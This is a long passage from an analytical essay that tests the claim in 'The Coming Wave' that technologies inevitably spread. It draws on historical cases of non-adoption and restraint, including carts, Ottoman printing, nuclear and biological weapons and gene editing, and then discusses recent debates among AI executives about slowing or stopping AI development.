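Historians usually attribute the lack of wheeled transport to the tsetse fly, whose bite infects draught animals with a deadly disease, and to the cost of building roads through forest. Law mostly blames bad roads. Chaves, Engerman and Robinson (2013), in *Reinventing the Wheel*, find both explanations inadequate. A colonial report of 1919 counted over three million cattle in Northern Nigeria, where carts were practically unknown. The Asante empire, in what is now Ghana, built a network of roads through forest but ran no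 wheeled traffic on them.

The Asante example is weaker evidence than it seems. Charney's *Before and after the wheel* explains that these roads were for people on foot, who could step over roots and stumps. When missionaries gave the Asante king a carriage in the early 1840s, he had to have fallen trees cleared from the road and his capital's streets widened. Heavy rain washed out road surfaces, so keeping many of the roads fit for wheels would have been expensive.

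Chaves and colleagues also tried to calculate whether wheels would have saved money. They estimated what it would have cost to move the Gold Coast railway's 1909 freight by other means. Hand trucks pushed by teams of six to eight men would have saved £415,559 compared with porters, or 1.6 percent of national income. Each man on a hand truck moved about 127 kilograms, compared with 27 kilograms when he carried the load on his head.

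That saving depends on what porters cost, and Chaves and colleagues use two different figures. Their hand-truck calculation uses about four shillings per ton-mile, but their main railway calculations use one shilling and ten pence, the same as their figure for hand trucks, which leaves no saving. They also omit the cost of making roads fit for hand trucks, which was the objection they set out to answer. Their result for railways is much stronger, with yearly returns of around 100 percent in Nigeria even after counting construction, but no West African state before colonial rule could have built a railway without foreign engineers.

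So it still seems most likely that people did not adopt carts, though the reason is still disputed. Forced labour may be part of it. Chaves and colleagues note that rulers could compel people to carry loads for less than a market wage, and such a ruler has little reason to pay for carts, even if they would make the country richer.

In the 1890s the Asante government twice signed agreements with British businessmen to build a railway. Colonial officials harassed the first businessman until he gave up, and Britain sent troops to the Asante capital, Kumasi, before the second plan could start. Chaves and colleagues think that Britain did not want an African state to modernise independently. Britain showed restraint only in the sense of refusing to share the technology, and only until it was in control. The colonial government's own railway reached Kumasi in 1903.

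### Carts on Japan's highways

The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, is the closest example of a government restricting the wheel itself. *Matsudaira Sadanobu and vehicles* (Sand, 2026), drawing on the historian Constantine Vaporis's study of the highway system, reports that the shogunate kept carts off most of the main highways but allowed them between Kyoto, Fushimi and Ōtsu, where they damaged the road. European visitors praised the smoothness of the other highways, which one of them, Carl Peter Thunberg, attributed to the absence of carts.

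Road repair was therefore one good reason for the limits. Sand thinks jobs were another, since packhorse drivers objected to carts and the government seems to have listened. In the same exchange, the historian Amy Stanley objects that the highways were short of porters for official traffic, and that the government might have been glad to be rid of the ones it had. Beatrice Bodart-Bailey stresses defence, because slow roads gave the shogun time to stop an enemy, and adds that few stretches were fit for horse-drawn carts anyway. In a popular story, the statesman Matsudaira Sadanobu rejects a proposal to allow carts in the late 18th century, but neither Sand nor the others could find a source for the story.

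The case is an example of restraint, though a limited one. Carts were evidently useful, since they ran where the government allowed them and packhorse drivers objected to the competition. None of the historians cites the text of a ban or the date when it lapsed. The shogunate's similar policy at the Ōi River, where porters carried travellers across, ended soon after the shogunate fell. A ferry opened there in 1871 and a bridge in 1879.

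### A law with no deadline

Suleyman could fairly reply that all of these exceptions ended. Cars and lorries now run in Syria, Mexico, Ghana and Japan, and the wheel is about as close to universal as any technology. On this view, the camel only delayed the wheel in the Middle East.

The reply is true, but it took much more than demand and falling prices to end some of the exceptions. In Mexico, carts came with Spanish conquerors and their oxen. In West Africa, wheeled transport became common under colonial rule, along with steam and petrol engines. Motor vehicles eventually replaced the camels that had displaced ox carts, but a motor vehicle is a very different machine from an ox cart.

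The length of the delays is a bigger problem. The Middle East went without carts for some 1,300 years, and Mexico had none until about 5,000 years after the wagon at Bronocice. If a law of spread allows gaps this long, hardly any evidence could count against it, because any place without the technology can be treated as one it has not reached yet. Such a law also can't predict whether a new technology will arrive in ten years or in fifty generations.

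A more useful version would say that a technology spreads within a few centuries where people are in contact with its users, have the other things it needs, and have no cheaper alternative. This claim could be proved false, and Northern Nigeria, which had cattle but no carts, may be a counterexample. It fits the wheel's rapid early spread and its replacement by the camel much better than a law without conditions does. Japan's case suggests adding the condition that the government doesn't obstruct the technology.

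## Have societies held back technologies they could have used?

Suleyman and Bhaskar accept that people have often tried to stop a technology. survival8's *The Real Problem Isn't Invention. It's Containment (Ch3)* (2026), a reader's summary, says that Chapter 3 of *The Coming Wave* covers guilds that smashed machines, monarchs who banned tools, Japan's long isolation, China's rejection of Western technologies and the Ottoman Empire's slowness to take up printing. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that all these refusals eventually failed, and that waves look inevitable because demand proved stronger than resistance.

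Suleyman and Bhaskar allow one partial exception, nuclear weapons. The bomb is very complex and expensive to build, and the nuclear powers deliberately worked to stop others from getting it. They also had a good deal of luck. Suleyman and Bhaskar call other successes "rare and often flawed", including the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They argue that none of these stopped a wave of general-purpose technology.

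### Did the sultans ban printing?

In the usual account, the Ottoman sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it lasted until 1727. The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts this account. Schwartz examines how Western and Arabic histories came to rely on a few early European accounts, and contrasts the belief in a ban with the surviving documents on the government's position, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Languagehat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?*, which discusses an essay by the historian Anton Howes, mentions differing claims that the supposed ban covered Arabic characters, the Arabic or Turkish languages, or all printing.

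Jewish printers were at work in the Ottoman Empire from 1493, Armenians and Greeks followed, and Ottoman readers could get Arabic books printed in Italy. But for more than two centuries nobody in Istanbul printed in Arabic script for Muslim readers. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, permission to do so. Sabev (2019) describes the press as a private undertaking that the authorities supported but did not initiate. The permission excluded religious books, so the government controlled some of what Muslims could print, whether or not it had ever banned printing outright.

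Historians also disagree about why nobody opened such a press sooner. According to *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital*, the historian Christoph Neumann dismisses the idea that Islam and printing were incompatible. Some economists still think the sultans deliberately blocked printing in Arabic script. That would be restraint lasting more than two centuries, far longer than the 20 years by which the scribes' guild delayed printing in Paris. But if Schwartz is right, much of the delay may have been non-adoption, because readers were content with manuscripts.

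Neither version fits Suleyman's explanation well. Ahmed III permitted printing without being forced to by demand. Müteferrika then published only 17 works in 13 years, so there is little sign that many buyers had been waiting.

### How reviewers took the history

Most reviewers accept Suleyman's history and criticise other parts of the book. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain reviewing it for Air University, repeats the Ottoman case as an example of failed containment, but says that Suleyman overstates the danger and that the ten proposed steps are "grandiose and largely unattainable". Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, writing for NDU Press in January 2025, call the book's account of the containment problem "spot on" but reject its reliance on the nation-state. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier in October 2023, agrees that technological progress is unstoppable and doubts that governments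 can do more than limit the damage. A reviewer for Raspberry Pi's magazine objects that Suleyman dismisses containment at the start and then offers it as the solution.

Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), come closest to challenging Suleyman's history. They write that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor "simplistic", but they don't name a historian or a case that the metaphor gets wrong. They spend most of their review on his remedies. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, and they reply that putting a man on the moon was a well-defined engineering problem, whereas making AI safe worldwide would be more like ending poverty.

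### Critics who collect cases of restraint

The most direct challenge to Suleyman's history came from people writing before his book appeared in September 2023, who were arguing against the general belief that nobody can stop technology. In August 2022 Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, published *Paths Untaken*, on the history of technological restraint and its lessons for AI. In December 2022 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which lists technologies that people have slowed or forgone despite apparent incentives. They include human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives, some recombinant DNA experiments, new recreational drugs and a vaccine for strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

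In 2023 AI Impacts followed this with a project on "technological temptations", cases in which someone had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger wrote case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

These lists correct a bias. We know about the technologies that overcame opposition because we use them, while a technology that nobody built leaves historians little to study. But the critics can be as imprecise about restraint as Suleyman is about proliferation. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, so at most people slowed that technology down. The strep A ban followed an early trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, and it eventually ended. A case counts as restraint only if someone knowingly gave up a real advantage, and it also matters how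 long they kept to the decision and who cheated.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Several other states could have built or kept nuclear weapons but did not. Sweden ran a weapons programme and ended it in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to build a bomb but have not built one.

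Nuclear controls took a long time to establish. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that the Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed, and that test-ban and non-proliferation agreements came later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Exporters also restricted sensitive equipment, and American protection gave allies less reason to want their own bomb.

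Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had serious failures. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The states that already had the bomb didn't show much restraint either, and held around 70,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s.

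Restraint doesn't explain all of the gap between today's nine nuclear states and Kennedy's 15 or 20. Kennedy was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed, and may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Still, Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa all paid for nuclear weapons programmes, so they evidently saw some advantage in having the bomb. And few states have it even though it is over 80 years old. Suleyman is right that luck helped to prevent a nuclear war, as when a Soviet submarine officer refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, but luck of that kind doesn't explain why so few states have the weapons.

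### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Nearly every state has now joined the convention and promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors. Negotiators worked for years on a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

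The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

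The Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful states, broke the agreement on an enormous scale for about 20 years. This is the best evidence for Suleyman's view that such bans are flawed. It also shows that the Soviet government thought the weapons were worth having, which undercuts the suggestion that everyone gave up something useless.

The American decision is harder to classify. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also did not want poorer states to take up a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision was therefore partly non-adoption, combined with a treaty to stop other states from adopting the weapons. As far as anyone knows, no state has used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the treaty.

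### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap and widely available tool. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

Other scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the laws and guidelines of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the country's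 drug regulator from considering applications to do so.

The restraint on heritable embryo editing has largely held so far. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but no birth is known to have followed. By late 2025, however, at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were openly working towards heritable editing to prevent disease.

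CRISPR is cheap enough that a small team with access to a fertility clinic could do what He Jiankui did, so cost can't explain why so few have tried. Weak demand may explain much of it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and editing can still cause unintended changes. Editing will be harder to hold back if it becomes safe and parents start to want it for other reasons, such as height or intelligence.

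### Are these technologies too narrow to tell us about AI?

Suleyman's answer is that general-purpose technologies will always be harder to contain than a "constrained, single-task technology, stuck in a tiny niche with few dependencies", a line that Mitcham and Fuchs quote. According to survival8 (2026), Chapter 13 returns to this point by contrasting a nuclear weapon, which is specific, with a computer, which is "omni-use".

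The three cases partly support this. Making the material for a nuclear bomb takes large, conspicuous plants that inspectors can look for. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and cheating on biological weapons was massive. Few parents have wanted gene editing so far. AI, by contrast, is in great demand. Companies and armies already use it for thousands of purposes, and anyone can copy a trained model in minutes.

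How narrow a contained technology is depends partly on which uses governments choose to forbid. Nuclear physics and molecular biology have many uses, and governments encouraged most of them while forbidding a few. Since the book counts stopping a single use as containment, governments can contain part of a general-purpose technology and allow the rest, as they did when they restricted bombs but let reactors spread. This is harder with AI, because a reactor has to be diverted or rebuilt before it can be used to make a bomb, while a model that finds software flaws for repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

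Grace's essay instead questions the incentives behind the common description of AI as an arms race that no one can risk leaving. Grace points out that a race makes sense only if the winner gets something worth having. If there is a serious chance that advanced AI would kill or disempower everyone, including the winner, building it is in no one's interest, and self-interest would be enough reason for a government that understood this to stop. The argument is strong for any government that shares Grace's estimate of the risk, but weak for one that thinks the danger is small or that a rival will build the system anyway.

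More recent critics also reject inevitability. Khooshabeh and Underwood argue that competition between states follows from a choice "we are free to make", and that governments could cooperate instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Their proposal relies on the most capable models needing huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Training such a model is therefore still expensive and hard to hide, like enriching uranium, even if using one is not. Suleyman and Bhaskar accept part of this. They propose export controls and think "The wave can be slowed, at least for some period of time".

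### How far AI models have spread

AI seems to follow Suleyman's law most closely in the copying of finished models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed models available to the public.

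If the gap stays that small, a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself delays its spread by only months. And nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But public comparisons leave out unreleased models, so closed models may be further ahead than they appear. The spread of open-weight models also depends on a few developers who spend heavily on training and then give the result away. They could stop publishing, or their governments could stop them. In that respect, the spread of AI models is easier to interrupt than the spread of fire, which anyone could carry to a new place.

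### What Suleyman says now

Suleyman has run Microsoft's consumer AI business since 2024 and now leads its effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. On 6 November 2025 he set out Microsoft's aims in an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He told Axios the same day that such a system must be "subservient to humans", and rejected the idea of a race. But he also told Fortune (2025) that "we should accelerate" and go as fast as possible while avoiding harm.

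Suleyman was more specific on 11 December 2025, when he said that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). According to the text of the interview, he added that Microsoft would hold back until it could prove that the system would remain safe (Bloomberg, 2025). He thought everybody should agree to this, but called it a novel position in the industry.

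By September 2026, Anthropic had called for slower AI development, and leaders at OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar calls, according to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*. On 14 September, Suleyman said it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean telling third parties how capable their models are, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*. Two days later he criticised Anthropic, saying that the way it trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*.

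Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join the effort to pace AI development, citing legal liability and competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that by 20 September plaintiffs were making the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals. Companies that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law unless a government tells them to do it, a problem that the states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not have.

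International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) reports Suleyman's most recent statement, made to Axios on 30 November 2026: "If we can't align it, we should not build it." In that case, he added, "we should stop entirely". The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he also asked for more safeguards and a measured pace of innovation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible".

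A conditional promise to stop is consistent with the book's claim that containment must be possible, but harder to reconcile with its explanation of why containment fails. If demand overwhelms resistance, Microsoft's customers would buy from a company that had not stopped. For "stop entirely" to work, Meta and the developers of open-weight models would also have to stop, and Suleyman has not said what would make them do so.
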